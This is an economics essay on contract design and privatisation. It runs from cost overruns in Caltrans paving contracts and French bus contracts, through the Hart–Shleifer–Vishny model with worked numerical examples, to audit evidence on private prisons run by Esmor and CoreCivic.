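On the Big Dig, the road tunnels under Boston, 12,000 changes to more than 150 design and construction contracts led to $1.6 billion in cost overruns. The *Boston Globe* traced about $1.1 billion of this to deficient designs. Much of the extra work may have been necessary even if the drawings had been perfect, so these sums don't measure waste.

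In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2007) tried to separate the direct cost of changed work from what they call adaptation costs, the further costs a change causes through such things as idle crews, rearranged deliveries and disputes. They collected 414 paving contracts that California's transport department, Caltrans, awarded in 1999 and 2000. Caltrans engineers estimate how many tons of asphalt or yards of pavement a job needs, contractors bid a price for each unit, and the lowest total wins. The unit prices are fixed in advance, but the quantities can change. On average, the winning bid was $3.2 million and Caltrans ended up paying about $155,000 more.

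Nobody records these costs, so the researchers inferred them from the bids. If contractors expect changes to bring in an extra dollar of profit, competition should make them bid a dollar less. For some kinds of change, bids instead rose by about two dollars for every dollar Caltrans later paid. If contractors were bidding close to cost, each dollar of extra payment came with about three dollars of extra cost.

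Difficult roads could produce the same pattern, because they would cost more to build and need more changes. Bajari and colleagues therefore controlled for each firm's distance from the site and for Caltrans's own estimate for each job, which alone accounts for almost all the variation in bids. They also checked the result using the identity of the Caltrans engineer in charge, because engineers have some discretion over payments for changes. Adaptation costs still came to about ten per cent of the winning bid. In the version published in 2014, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis estimate them at 7.5 to 14 per cent, much more than the markups that contractors earned from private information and weak competition.

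That is large for an industry whose listed firms report profit margins below 3 per cent. But Caltrans would not necessarily save ten per cent by switching to cost-plus. A crew stopped by unstable subsoil loses the day no matter who pays for it. Cost-plus would remove some of the haggling, but it would also remove the contractor's incentive to lay asphalt efficiently.

Contractors can also profit from a faulty specification by estimating quantities more accurately than the engineers did. Suppose a bidder expects the job to need 30,000 tons of asphalt instead of the estimated 25,000, and 7,000 square yards of pavement instead of 10,000. If it raises its asphalt price from $25.00 to $26.60 and cuts its pavement price from $9 to $5, its total bid stays the same, but it collects $20,000 more if its forecast is right. Bajari and colleagues found little of this. Contractors raised their price by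 only about a quarter of one per cent on an item that would overrun by ten per cent. Caltrans can reject lopsided bids and reopen the price of any item that overruns by more than 25 per cent.

Private owners don't have to hold an auction. In *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2009) studied building contracts awarded in Northern California between 1995 and 2000 and concluded that auctions may work badly when a project is complex and its design incomplete. An auction also makes it harder for the buyer to ask the builder's advice while the drawings can still be changed.

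### French buses

The California study measures the cost of changes but not the savings from a fixed price. In *Incentive Regulatory Policies* (2002), Philippe Gagnepain and Marc Ivaldi estimated those savings for urban transport in France, where towns hire operators under either fixed-price or cost-plus contracts. They concluded that operators on fixed prices worked harder to keep costs down. Of the contracts they compared for a town that doesn't know its operator's costs, cost-plus produced the lowest welfare.

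They assumed that operators on cost-plus contracts make no effort and estimated the other operators' effort from cost data, without observing it directly. So the study is better evidence of how large the effect is than of whether it exists. It is also about costs and subsidies, and a bus company can reduce both by cleaning the seats less often.

In *The Cost of Contract Renegotiation* (2013), Gagnepain, Ivaldi and David Martimort studied towns and operators that revise their terms from one contract to the next. They found that subsidies were higher after a cost-plus contract than after a fixed-price one. They estimated that if towns could commit to terms for longer, the gains would be significant but would go mostly to the operators, so a town council might reasonably choose not to pursue longer commitments.

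### When US agencies may use each contract

The US government moved further towards fixed prices on April 30, 2026, when *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (Executive Order 14402) made them the default. Officials who want another type of contract must justify it in writing, and the head of the agency must approve it if its value is above $100 million at the Defense Department, $35 million at NASA, $25 million at the Department of Homeland Security or $10 million at any other agency. Emergency work, research and the early development of major systems are exempt from this approval. The order also told each agency to try to renegotiate its ten largest contracts that are not fixed-price, with similar exemptions.

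*Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026) supplied the wording for agencies to adopt by July 15, 2026. An agency must use a firm fixed price when the risk is minimal or reasonably predictable. It may reimburse costs only if it can't define its requirements well enough for a fixed price, or can't estimate the costs accurately enough, and it may never reimburse costs for commercial products and services. Reimbursement also requires that the contractor's accounts can separate out the costs of the job and that the agency has the staff to monitor it. Most of these conditions are older than the order, which mainly added the default and the approvals. The permanent regulation is still unsettled. A proposed rewrite of this part appeared on September 18, with comments due by October 19 and no date for a final rule, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR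 Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

The two grounds for reimbursing costs and the exemption for research are close to the conditions under which Bajari and Tadelis's model favours cost-plus. But an official who needs a senior signature for cost-plus may be tempted to put a fixed price on a half-finished design, and disputes over changes could then use up the savings. Unmeasured quality is not a separate ground, so an official who feared that a fixed price would lead to rougher guards would have to argue that good guarding is a requirement nobody can define sufficiently.

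### Contractors who feel cheated

Besides taking time and money, haggling may make people do worse work afterwards, as Oliver Hart and John Moore proposed in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008). A court can make a builder put up the wall in the drawings, but it can't make him mention that the door would be better on the other side. Hart and Moore assume that this sort of help takes almost no effort, and that people will give it if they feel they got what the contract entitled them to and hold some of it back if they don't.

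What people feel entitled to is the important assumption. In the model, each side feels entitled to the best outcome that the contract allows. Suppose the contract lets the parties settle on any price between p_L and p_H, and they settle on p. The contractor feels short by p_H − p and the buyer by p − p_L. These add up to p_H − p_L whatever p is, so splitting the difference doesn't help. If each dollar of grievance leads to shading that costs the other side σ dollars, the total loss is

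σ(p_H − p_L).

A single price agreed in advance reduces this to zero. Buyers can shade too, for instance by being slow to answer the contractor's questions.

The drawback of a single price is that it may not suit every situation. Suppose the government and the contractor sign before they know how many prisoners are coming or how hard the ground is, and that either can walk away later (in millions of dollars):

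| Situation | Value of the wing | Cost of building it | Prices both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few prisoners, easy ground | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 to 3.2 |
| Many prisoners, hard ground | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| Many prisoners, easy ground | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 to 4.5 |

No single price works in all three situations. At a fixed price of 3.2, nobody builds the wing on hard ground, which wastes a surplus of 1. If the contract instead allows any price from 3.2 to 3.5, the wing is always built. In the first two situations, only one price in that range is acceptable to both sides, so there is nothing to resent. In the third, both sides would accept any price in the range, and with σ = 0.25 resentment reduces the surplus by 0.075. If the three situations are equally likely, the flexible contract loses 0.025 on average and the fixed price loses 0.333. Rigid contracts are better when the surprises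 that would make them fail are rare. For example, if hard ground has a 2 per cent chance and the third situation a 50 per cent chance, the fixed price loses only 0.02 on average, while the flexible contract loses 0.0375.

Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder (2011) tested the idea in the laboratory in *Contracts as Reference Points—Experimental Evidence*. Volunteers played buyers and sellers. A buyer could choose a rigid contract, in which competition between sellers set a single price, or a flexible one, in which it set only the lowest price allowed. The seller's cost then turned out to be low or high. The rigid contract allowed trade only if the cost was low, while the flexible one allowed trade either way and let the buyer pick a price from the permitted range. Finally, the seller chose normal or low quality.

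Low quality hurt the buyer and cost the seller slightly more than normal quality did, so no seller could gain by choosing it. Sellers chose it about 6 per cent of the time under rigid contracts and at least a quarter of the time under flexible ones, even though they earned more on average under flexible contracts. Sellers apparently resented a price of 41 set by auction less than a price of 51 from a buyer who could have offered 140. Fehr and his coauthors concluded that competition beforehand makes the terms seem legitimate. The basic pattern held in their later experiment (2015), which let the parties make informal promises and renegotiate.

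This is good evidence that the motive exists, but weaker evidence of how much damage the motive does on a building site, where the sums are larger and the firm's owners may be several layers away from anyone who feels insulted. But the foreman who decides whether to mention the door can feel insulted too, and he may well know about the argument over the invoice.

### Two motives for the same bad work

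The two theories are about different features of a contract. Shading to save money depends on the power of the contract's incentives, and shading out of grievance depends on how much the contract leaves for the parties to settle later. A fixed price seems to encourage the first and discourage the second, but the theories need not give opposite advice, because a contract can combine low power with rigidity. An agreed hourly rate with reimbursed materials, for example, has low power and is quite rigid.

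| Contract | Shading to save money | Shading out of grievance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price from an auction, no changes | Yes, where quality costs money | Little |
| Fixed price, many disputed changes | Yes, where quality costs money | Yes |
| Cost-plus, fee agreed and costs undisputed | No | Little |
| Cost-plus, fee left for later | No | Yes |

The predictions differ in the first and last rows. A contractor that won a fair auction and has no complaint about the price will still hire cheaper guards if it can keep the difference. A cost-plus contractor whose client has just beaten down its fee may do careless work even though this saves it nothing. Another test is to start reimbursing a badly performing contractor for the full cost of better work. This removes the financial reason for poor work, but if the problem was resentment, the work should stay poor until the quarrel is settled.

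Saving money should be the stronger motive for cutting quality when good quality is expensive, the specification is loose and the job runs for years with few changes. Prisons fit this description, since better guards cost more in wages every day and a quarrel over one change order is soon forgotten. Grievance should matter more when quality consists mainly of attention and goodwill and the two sides keep having to renegotiate, as in a kitchen renovation.

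## Who may cut costs without asking: the Hart–Shleifer–Vishny model

A prison company on a fixed price gains by replacing experienced guards with novices, but only if nobody can stop it. A public warden would need the government's permission to do the same. Hart and colleagues built their model on this difference. In the model, both the private and the public manager receive a fixed sum, and quality differs because the private manager can act without permission.

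### Two kinds of idea

The government and a manager first sign a contract for the basic good, which is the part of the service that they can describe in advance. For a prison, that might be 500 beds, three meals a day and a minimum number of guards. The contract sets a price P₀, which is the company's fee if the manager owns the prison and the manager's wage if the government owns it. The basic good is worth B₀ to the public and costs C₀ to provide.

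The manager then spends time looking for two kinds of improvement, which Hart and colleagues call innovations. Effort e goes into saving money, for example by finding cheaper guards. It saves c(e) but lowers quality by an amount worth b(e) to the public. (This b is a function, unrelated to the b in the payment rule.) Effort i goes into raising quality, for example through a better way of keeping the wings secure. It is worth β(i) after subtracting what the improvement costs to run. The service then has the value and cost

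B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i),  C = C₀ − c(e),

and the manager also bears the effort itself, e + i. Savings and quality gains come more slowly as effort increases, while the harm grows at a steady or rising rate.

The contract is too vague for either kind of idea to breach it. Once the manager has had an idea, both sides can see what it would do, but no court could verify this, so they can't agree on a payment beforehand and have to bargain afterwards. Using an idea changes how the prison is run, and only the holder of the residual control rights may approve such a change.

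### Bargaining over ideas

Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the joint gain from an agreement equally, so the outcome of the bargaining depends on what would happen without one.

Suppose that the manager owns the prison. The cheaper guards can start on Monday, and the manager keeps c(e) while the public suffers b(e). The manager could introduce the security improvement on Monday too, but the government would owe nothing for it, so the manager waits for an offer. The improvement is therefore all they have to bargain about, and the manager gets half its value. This leaves the manager with

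P₀ − C₀ + c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i.

If the government owns the prison, the manager needs approval for both ideas, and the government cares about the harm. It values the cheaper guards at only c(e) − b(e). It can also manage without this particular manager to some extent, because once somebody has explained a new shift rota, another warden can run most of it. Let ρ be the share of the gains that the government would lose by replacing the manager, so that ρ = 1 if the manager is irreplaceable and ρ = 0 if anyone could take over. (Hart and colleagues write λ.) The two sides bargain over that share alone, and the manager gets half of it, leaving

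P₀ − C₀ + (ρ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i.

In each case the manager keeps adding effort until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs. For society, effort should continue until the last unit adds 1 to the full gain, c(e) − b(e) + β(i). Taking derivatives gives these conditions:

| | Effort on savings, e | Effort on quality, i |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private owner | c′ = 1 | ½β′ = 1 |
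| Public manager | (ρ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 | (ρ/2)β′ = 1 |

According to Proposition 1, a private owner puts too much effort into savings, because the owner's condition for savings leaves out b′, and too little into quality, because the government captures half the benefit. According to Proposition 2, a public manager puts too little effort into both, and less into quality than a private owner would, unless ρ = 1, when their efforts on quality are equal.

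The public manager avoids cost cuts that harm inmates only because the government won't pay much for them, not because public ownership makes the manager any kinder.

### A worked example

Let c(e) = 4√e and b(e) = ke, where k is now the harm from each unit of effort spent on savings. Then c′ = 2/√e, and the private owner's condition gives e = 4 whatever k is. This effort saves 8 and does 4k of harm. The public manager's condition gives √e = 2/(2/ρ + k), so the manager's effort is always lower than the owner's. The table shows the net gain from the cost innovation, which is the saving minus the harm and the effort.

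| k | ρ | Private owner | Public manager | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 8 − 0.40 − 4 = 3.60 | 3.81 − 0.09 − 0.91 = 2.81 | 3.64 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8 − 2.00 − 4 = 2.00 | 3.20 − 0.32 − 0.64 = 2.24 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 − 2.00 − 4 = 2.00 | 1.78 − 0.10 − 0.20 = 1.48 | 2.67 |

With k = 0.1, cutting costs does so little harm that the private owner comes close to the efficient result despite ignoring that harm. The public manager finds less than half of the savings.

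Raising k to 0.5 makes public ownership better, although the public manager still finds less than half the savings. With ρ = 1, the two forms of ownership are equally good when k is about 0.41.

Lowering ρ to 0.5 makes private ownership better again, even though cutting costs is as harmful as before. The public manager now expects a quarter of the net gain from any idea and hardly looks for one. The break-even value of k rises to about 0.65. Opponents of privatisation therefore need to consider how little a public manager might look for ideas, as well as show that private companies save money at the expense of quality.

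The example meets one of the model's assumptions only over a limited range. Hart and colleagues assume that an extra saving is always worth at least the harm it does, so c′ − b′ never falls below zero. With these functions, that is true only up to e = 4/k², which is 16 when k = 0.5. All the efforts in the table are well below that. When each extra unit of effort does the same harm but saves less and less, the extra harm eventually exceeds the extra saving, so it makes sense to read the assumption as applying only to efforts that managers might choose.

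### Cheaper, but better or worse

Propositions 3 and 4 give the conditions under which one form of ownership is definitely better. Private ownership is better if cutting costs does almost no harm. It is also better if cutting costs can save very little, and so can do very little harm, as long as the public manager is at least partly replaceable. In that case only the quality ideas matter, and the private owner has more of them.

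Public ownership is better if the harm from cost cutting cancels nearly all of the saving and either the public manager is almost irreplaceable or there is little scope for improving quality. When the harm is that large, a private owner spends a lot of effort on cost-cutting ideas that are worth almost nothing to society. The second condition is needed because the private owner might otherwise make up for this with much better ideas for improving quality.

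Proposition 5 shows that the service always costs less under private ownership than under public ownership, because the private owner puts more effort into savings, but quality may be higher or lower. Adding a quality innovation of β(i) = 4√i to the example with k = 0.5 produces both outcomes. The private owner chooses i = 1, which raises quality by 4, but the cheaper guards lower it by 2, leaving it 2 above the basic good. An irreplaceable public manager also raises quality by 4 but lowers it by only 0.32, leaving it 3.68 above. A replaceable public manager with ρ = 0.5 raises it by 2 and lowers it by 0.10, leaving it 1.90 above. Private provision is therefore cheaper than both, with lower quality than under the irreplaceable manager and slightly higher quality than under the replaceable one.

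"Cheaper" here means the prison costs less to run. Whether the taxpayer pays less depends on P₀, which the two sides settle at the start according to their bargaining power. A government that signs with the only bidder in the county may get very little of the saving.

### Strong incentives or freedom to act

Laffont and Tirole's model of experience goods also predicts that a contractor with strong incentives to cut costs will provide worse quality. Hart and colleagues say that their own model would be similar without the quality innovation, and that private provision would then always be cheaper and worse. They included the innovation because they thought the evidence on quality was mixed, and that in arguably most cases private providers did better on both cost and quality.

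The two models also suggest different remedies. In Laffont and Tirole's model, quality falls because the contractor bears a large share of the costs, so a government worried about quality should reimburse more of them. In the Hart–Shleifer–Vishny model, quality falls because the owner can cut costs without permission, so the government should keep the right to refuse such cuts.

Suppose a prison contract keeps its fixed price but forbids the company to change its staffing without the government's approval. The company still bears all its costs, so the power of the contract is unchanged. But it must bargain over any staffing idea and gets half of c − b, just as an irreplaceable public manager would. With k = 0.5, the clause raises the net gain from 2.00 to 2.24. With k = 0.1, it lowers the gain from 3.60 to 2.81, because the company stops looking for savings that would have done little harm.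 The company's reward for quality ideas stays the same. Another compromise is to share ownership. *Partial Privatization and Incomplete Contracts* (Schmitz, 2001) showed that partial privatisation can be the best arrangement because it softens the drawbacks of both full public and full private ownership.

In his Nobel lecture, published as *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), Hart explains control with the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. Their contract doesn't mention ash, and ten years later ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. The mine may therefore supply high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig, and can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal. If the plant owned the mine, it could order the switch. In the same way, a government that owns a prison can forbid the warden to hire unskilled guards. The drawback in both cases is that a manager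 who needs the owner's approval for every idea has less reason to think of any.

Whoever controls the work will shade quality only if they also benefit from the savings. A company on a cost-plus contract doesn't. Giving the contract to a nonprofit doesn't fully remove the incentive because, as Hart notes, a nonprofit can spend its savings on higher salaries. In a large company, the manager may own very few shares, but Hart and colleagues expect the owners and managers to split the savings and ignore the harm, as a single owner would.

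### If costs can be shared after all

The assumption that no court can verify the manager's costs is strong, since governments regularly audit contractors and reimburse their costs. Hart and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the case of American hospitals. Private hospitals used to be paid on cost-plus terms, which the model can't represent, and this proved extremely expensive. Insurers and governments later moved towards fixed fees, which are much closer to the model, and concern about declining quality increased.

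Even when the government can share a contractor's costs, public ownership remains better if the danger to quality is serious. *The Proper Scope of Governments When Costs are Contractible* (Moen, 2003) adds cost-sharing to the model and also lets a private manager run up bills for perks, such as a better company car. Reimbursing part of the costs gives the manager less reason to cut quality, but it also means the manager pays less of the bill for perks. A government that owns the prison can watch spending more closely.

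*Outsourcing of Public Service Provision* (Knabe and Sørensen, 2006) reaches a different conclusion with a model of a care worker who divides the day between looking after a client, finding ways to save money, and taking coffee breaks. The government can occasionally check on the client and penalise bad care, but checking is expensive. A public employee on a fixed wage gains nothing from savings, so spends no time looking for them. A private provider does look for them and takes fewer breaks as a result, which makes each further minute with the client a bigger sacrifice. To get the same care from the private provider, the government has to check more. It also has to pay more, because a worker with so few breaks could find an easier job elsewhere. Outsourcing is worthwhile only if the savings exceed the combined cost of the extra checking and the higher pay.

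Knabe and Sørensen find that who owns the service makes no difference if payment can depend on the savings achieved. The government can then give a public employee a share of the savings, or take a share from a private provider, until both behave the same way.

This result depends on what each side knows. *The Proper Scope of Government Reconsidered* (Schmitz, 2023) points out that in the models that followed Hart and colleagues, ownership stops mattering once the parties can write incentive contracts, because both sides have the same information when they bargain. If one side knows more than the other, ownership matters even with incentive contracts. Bargaining can then also fail, leaving a good idea unused, which never happens in the 1997 model.

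Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a more basic objection in 1999, showing that a contract might get the parties to reveal what they know even if no court can see it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company says a new prison wing would cost it 3, and the government, which also knows the cost, says it is 2.6. The contract lets the government challenge the claim. The company must then pay a large fine to a third party, and it is offered 2.8 to build the wing. If it accepts, it must have lied, since it would lose money if its cost were really 3, and the third party gives the fine to the government. If it refuses, the government must pay a large fine too. The company therefore does best to tell the truth, and the government does best to challenge only lies. The parties could use the revealed costs to set payments, without needing to rely on ownership.

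Hart knows of no real contract that works like this. He takes this as a sign that people are less rational than the theory assumes, and it is one reason he turned to the idea of grievance described in the previous section. The objection weakens the foundations of the 1997 model, which assumes people are clever enough to foresee every bargain but not to write such a contract. But it doesn't show that real governments can close the gaps in their prison contracts.

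### Savings that do more harm than good

Hart and colleagues also assume that the saving is always at least as large as the harm. They admit that this may be false, for instance if a company saves money by not training its guards.

Suppose a staffing change would save a company $100,000 and do $300,000 of harm. Hart points out in his lecture that the two sides should then renegotiate, and the company shouldn't make the change. Without an agreement, the company would make the change and gain $100,000. Dropping it leaves the two sides together $200,000 better off. If they split that gain equally, as the model assumes, the government pays the company $200,000 not to make the change. In general the company gets half the sum of the harm and the saving, (b + c)/2, so a more harmful idea is worth more to it. Hart concludes that a private provider has too much incentive to develop such ideas, even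 if nobody ever uses them. A public manager has no reason to look for them, because the government would refuse to allow them.

All this assumes that the government learns of the change in time and understands its effects. If the government notices only after two years of fights on the wings, the harm has already happened and there is nothing left to renegotiate.

### Users who can go elsewhere

Hart and colleagues say that competition for users is perhaps the most important omission from their model. If people can judge a service and choose among many providers at every level of quality, a provider that cuts quality has to lower its price by the full amount of the harm. It therefore bears b(e) as well as keeping c(e), and it receives all of β(i) instead of half. Private ownership is then fully efficient. In the example with k = 0.5, the private owner's effort on savings would fall from 4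 to 1.78, and the net gain would rise from 2.00 to 2.67. A public manager would still need the government's approval for any change.

The government can pay for the service without losing this advantage, as long as users choose where to go. Hart and colleagues therefore think the case for school vouchers is very strong, provided parents can tell good schools from bad ones. Schools that receive the same voucher for every child can't compete on price, so they have to compete on quality. But they may also compete by turning away children who are expensive to teach, and Hart and colleagues leave open whether contracts could prevent that. Competition should work less well for hospitals, because patients often can't tell whether a hospital has withheld care to save money.

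Competition for prisoners is even harder to imagine. If convicts could choose their prison, companies might attract them with drugs, gangs and easy escapes. Judges could choose instead and send more people to the better prisons, but some might prefer bad prisons as a harsher punishment, and companies would then cater to those judges.

Competition among companies for the government's contract doesn't obviously favour private provision, because a government can replace a bad public manager as well as a company that does a bad job.

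### Governments with motives of their own

The basic model assumes that the government acts in the public interest. Hart and colleagues relax this in two ways, which have opposite effects.

Suppose a corrupt politician decides whether to privatise a prison, and an honest official then negotiates the contract. If the arrangement creates a surplus of $10 million, the company that owns the prison can expect half of it, so companies competing for the prison will offer the politician bribes of up to $5 million. A would-be public warden has no job security, since the official could appoint someone else before signing anything. The warden can't expect any of the surplus, so won't pay a bribe. The politician will therefore privatise the prison even if public ownership would be better.

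Other politicians want votes rather than bribes. They may use public services to give their supporters jobs or above-market wages. This is easier if the government runs the service itself, so politicians who do this will privatise too little. The extra staff can even make quality too high. Hart and colleagues suggest this may have been true of state airlines such as Air France and Lufthansa. If so, a private airline with worse service might still be more efficient.

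Corruption therefore weakens the case for privatisation, while patronage strengthens it. A year later, in *State Versus Private Ownership* (1998), Shleifer was more favourable to private ownership. He argued that governments can pursue many social goals through contracts and regulation without owning anything, and he counted corruption as well as patronage among the reasons to prefer private provision. Corruption might count for or against privatisation, depending on when the politician can take bribes. The bribery example assumes that the politician can sell the prison cheaply and then has no further part in running it, but a politician who kept control of a public prison could take bribes from its suppliers for years.

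### Refuse collection and foreign policy

Refuse collection is the easiest case for private provision, because b(e) is small. Households can't easily choose their own collector, because sending several companies' trucks down the same street would be very expensive, but Hart and colleagues still favour private provision. Weapons are a good case too. A contract can specify their performance, and β(i) is large because new designs matter enormously.

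A private State Department is at the other extreme. Suppose the government signed a contract specifying a policy towards each country, and then Russia renounced communism. The government would need the contractor's agreement to change its policy, and the contractor could charge a great deal for it. A civil servant has to follow the new policy or be replaced. The problem here is that the government keeps needing changes, rather than that the contractor looks too hard for savings. The homeowner with the pink paint had a similar problem, but nobody could document the cost of a new policy towards Russia with receipts.

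If contractors could pay for this power in advance, the taxpayer would be no worse off, because companies that expected to extract $50 billion from the government over the years should bid about that much for the contract. But Hart and colleagues argue that no company has the money. A company couldn't borrow it either, because after receiving the loan it could threaten to stop extracting money from the government unless the bank reduced the debt.

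The same power makes it dangerous to privatise an army. A general may attempt a coup whether or not the state employs him, but a government can dismiss its own general as soon as it suspects him. If a private company held the nuclear weapons, the government would have to wait for a clear breach of contract before acting, and by then it might be too late.

*Outsourcing Public Services*, by Andersson, Jordahl and Josephson, reviews the evidence by arranging services by how hard it is to write contracts for them. Outsourcing had fairly good results for both cost and quality where the contracting problems were mild, but the results were mixed and leaned towards public provision where the problems were severe. This is roughly what the model predicts.

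### One contract to build and run a prison

Governments often hire one private company to build a facility and another to run it. In a public–private partnership, they give both jobs to the same company. *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership* (Hart, 2003) adapts the model to compare these two arrangements, leaving public ownership aside.

The builder now makes both kinds of effort while constructing the prison. Effort i produces a better building, perhaps one with more air and light, which improves the service by β(i) and cuts running costs by h(i) (Hart's γ). Effort e cuts running costs at the expense of quality. Hart's example is an electric fence, which reduces the number of guards needed to prevent escapes but may not be what the government had in mind. He assumes that effort e is never worthwhile for society, so its efficient level is zero.

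If the builder's job ends with the building, it gains nothing from lower running costs, so it puts up the cheapest prison the contract allows and chooses i = e = 0. The useful effort, i, is then too low, while the harmful effort, e, is at the right level. If the same company will also run the prison for a fixed price, it cares about running costs and chooses i and e so that h′ = 1 and c′ = 1. It builds a better prison but also puts up the fence. The prison is still not as good as it should be, because the company ignores β.

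The choice depends on which part of the job the contract can specify. In this example, β(i) = h(i) = 2√i, c(e) = 2e − e²/2 for e up to 2, and b(e) = 1.5e. A contract that can specify the building requires the efficient one, with i = 4, and a contract that can specify the service rules out the fence. The table shows the gain over a bare prison, after subtracting effort.

| What the contract can specify | Separate contracts | One contract for both |
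|---|---|---|
| The building only | 4 | 3 |
| The service only | 0 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 2 |

The result in the last row could reverse if the fence did enough harm. The other two rows illustrate Hart's conclusion that separate contracts are better when the building is easy to specify and the service isn't, and a single contract is better in the reverse case. He tentatively suggests separate contracts for prisons and schools. A single contract may suit hospitals, because the building is very complicated and there may be reasonable measures of how patients are treated.

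Hart warns that partnerships have a further disadvantage if the government writes a shorter contract, one that describes the service it wants and leaves the building to the company. The company is then free to skimp on the building, which may outweigh its stronger incentive to build well. People often recommend partnerships because they allow such contracts. Some policy makers also favour them as a cheap source of finance, which puzzles Hart because it is hard to think of anyone who can borrow more easily than a government that can raise taxes.

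In *Public–private partnerships versus traditional procurement*, Hoppe, Kusterer and Schmitz (2013) compared the two arrangements in a laboratory experiment. As the theory predicts, participants had stronger incentives to invest in reducing costs when one contractor both built and ran the facility. Such investments can improve the service, like the airy building, or worsen it, like the electric fence.

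## Private prisons: what the contracts cover and what the evidence shows

Hart and colleagues looked at the best American practice of the 1990s to see how much of a prison's quality a contract can protect. The American Correctional Association, a private body that accredits prisons, had 463 standards for adult institutions. A prison had to meet all 38 mandatory standards and 90 per cent of the others, so it could miss 42 of those and still be accredited. Only a small share of prisons, public or private, were accredited. But a government can write the standards into a contract. The Nashville contract, for example, gave the Corrections Corporation of America two years from opening to win accreditation.

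Most of the standards concern procedure. They typically require a prison to have a written policy on a matter and staff to deal with it, but let the prison decide what the policy should be. Even so, inmates can complain or sue when guards break a written rule. Some standards on food and health care set minimums. Those on food cover the number of meals, the calories, the time between meals and how the kitchen keeps food, so a company would find it hard to save much on food without breaking one.

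The terms on force are much looser. The mandatory standard allows guards to use force to defend themselves or others, to protect property and to prevent escapes, but "only as a last resort" and never as punishment. Guards must report each use of force, but one who has shoved an inmate can usually write that it was a last resort. The Nashville contract also let guards use non-deadly force to enforce the prison's rules and orders.

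The contracts also specified little about the guards' qualifications. The standards called for 120 hours of training in the first year and 40 in each later year, but included little about the quality of that training. In Nashville, a quarter of the security staff needed a year's experience of prison work when the prison opened and during its first year, so the rest could be novices.

### Cheaper guards

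Hart and colleagues estimate that private prisons cost perhaps 10 per cent less per inmate than public ones. Most of the difference comes from guards' pay, since public guards earned roughly 15 per cent more and labour makes up two-thirds of the cost of running a prison.

Some of this saving need not have hurt the inmates. If a company has no union to deal with and pays the same sort of guard less, the guards lose and the taxpayer may gain. The model is about savings such as hiring less capable guards, and Hart and colleagues think that private prisons did both. The 10 per cent figure is uncertain. It may be too high because private prisons seem to have received somewhat less violent inmates, and comparisons often left out the government's cost of supervising the prisons. But comparisons also often left out the capital cost of public prisons and the taxes that a private owner would have paid,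 which would make the figure too low.

On quality, Hart and colleagues had only what they called "shreds of evidence". In 1995 the state of Tennessee compared one private prison with two public ones and judged all three to be excellent. Over fifteen months, the private prison reported 214 injuries to inmates and staff, while the public prisons reported 21 and 51. It also reported 30 uses of force, against 4 and 6. The state played these figures down because the prisons may have recorded incidents differently. A prison that records every minor injury will look more violent than one that doesn't, but this probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap.

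### Shading and breach

Esmor ran a detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, for the federal immigration service. It held foreigners caught trying to enter the country through the New York airports, who were hardly dangerous criminals. Esmor had won the contract with a bid well below a competitor's, which was low partly because the company planned to pay lower wages. In June 1995 the detainees rioted. The guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

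The contract specified what types of worker Esmor should hire, but it still allowed the company to hire people whose experience was in guarding goods in warehouses, which is an example of quality shading. Esmor also breached the contract by giving its guards less training than the contract required. A government can deal with missing training by enforcing the existing contract, but to keep out the warehouse guards it would have needed a tighter contract or a right to veto appointments.

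The model explains only the first of these, because it assumes that companies keep to their contracts. The immigration service faced clear violations and did less about them than it could have. Esmor made weak enforcement easier by telling its guards not to share information with the officials on site and by encouraging the service to reassign an officer who had complained. So the case supports the model's account of the temptation, but it equally supports a cruder account in which a company cuts whatever it can get away with.

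Adams County, Mississippi, offers a cleaner example of shading. The Corrections Corporation of America (now CoreCivic) held about 2,300 men there for the Federal Bureau of Prisons at a fixed price. In May 2012 a riot at the prison killed a guard and injured about 20 people. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Prisons' Contract with CoreCivic, Inc* (2016) later found that the contract had no terms on guards' pay or qualifications. New guards earned $12.60 an hour, compared with $18.69 in the Bureau's own prisons. The Bureau wanted a degree or equivalent experience, while CoreCivic asked for nothing beyond high school. CoreCivic's guards also left much more often than the Bureau's.

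The contract required CoreCivic to keep staffing at 90 per cent of an agreed plan, but it didn't define how to count the staff. CoreCivic counted everyone on the payroll, however many hours they worked. By that count, staffing was better than at the time of the riot in 36 of the next 38 months. When the auditors added up the hours that guards had actually spent at their posts, staffing was worse than at the time of the riot in 19 of those 38 months. The Bureau agreed with CoreCivic that the contract allowed headcounts. The auditors calculated that with clearer wording the Bureau could have withheld about $1.9 million over four years for missing guards and medical staff.

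In the model, the two sides renegotiate once they can see the effects of a cost cut. At Adams County, the Bureau was slow to renegotiate even after a death. In its own report on the riot, it partly blamed the shortage of Spanish-speaking staff in a prison where most inmates were Mexican, and in its follow-up plan it recommended a contractual minimum for such staff. The Bureau did not add a requirement until June 2015, and it set no standard of fluency and no deadline. A month later, 4 of the 367 staff spoke fluent Spanish.

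### Fourteen prisons against fourteen

The largest official comparison is the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons' Monitoring of Contract Prisons* (2016). It covers the 14 prisons that three companies ran for the Bureau between 2011 and 2014, and 14 of the Bureau's own prisons with similar locations, sizes and security levels. The Bureau paid the companies a fixed monthly price. The table gives some results as monthly averages per 10,000 inmates.

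| Measure | Contract prisons | Bureau's own prisons |
|---|---|---|
| Assaults by inmates on inmates | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Assaults by inmates on staff | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Weapons found | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Guilty findings for serious misconduct | 77.9 | 64.7 |
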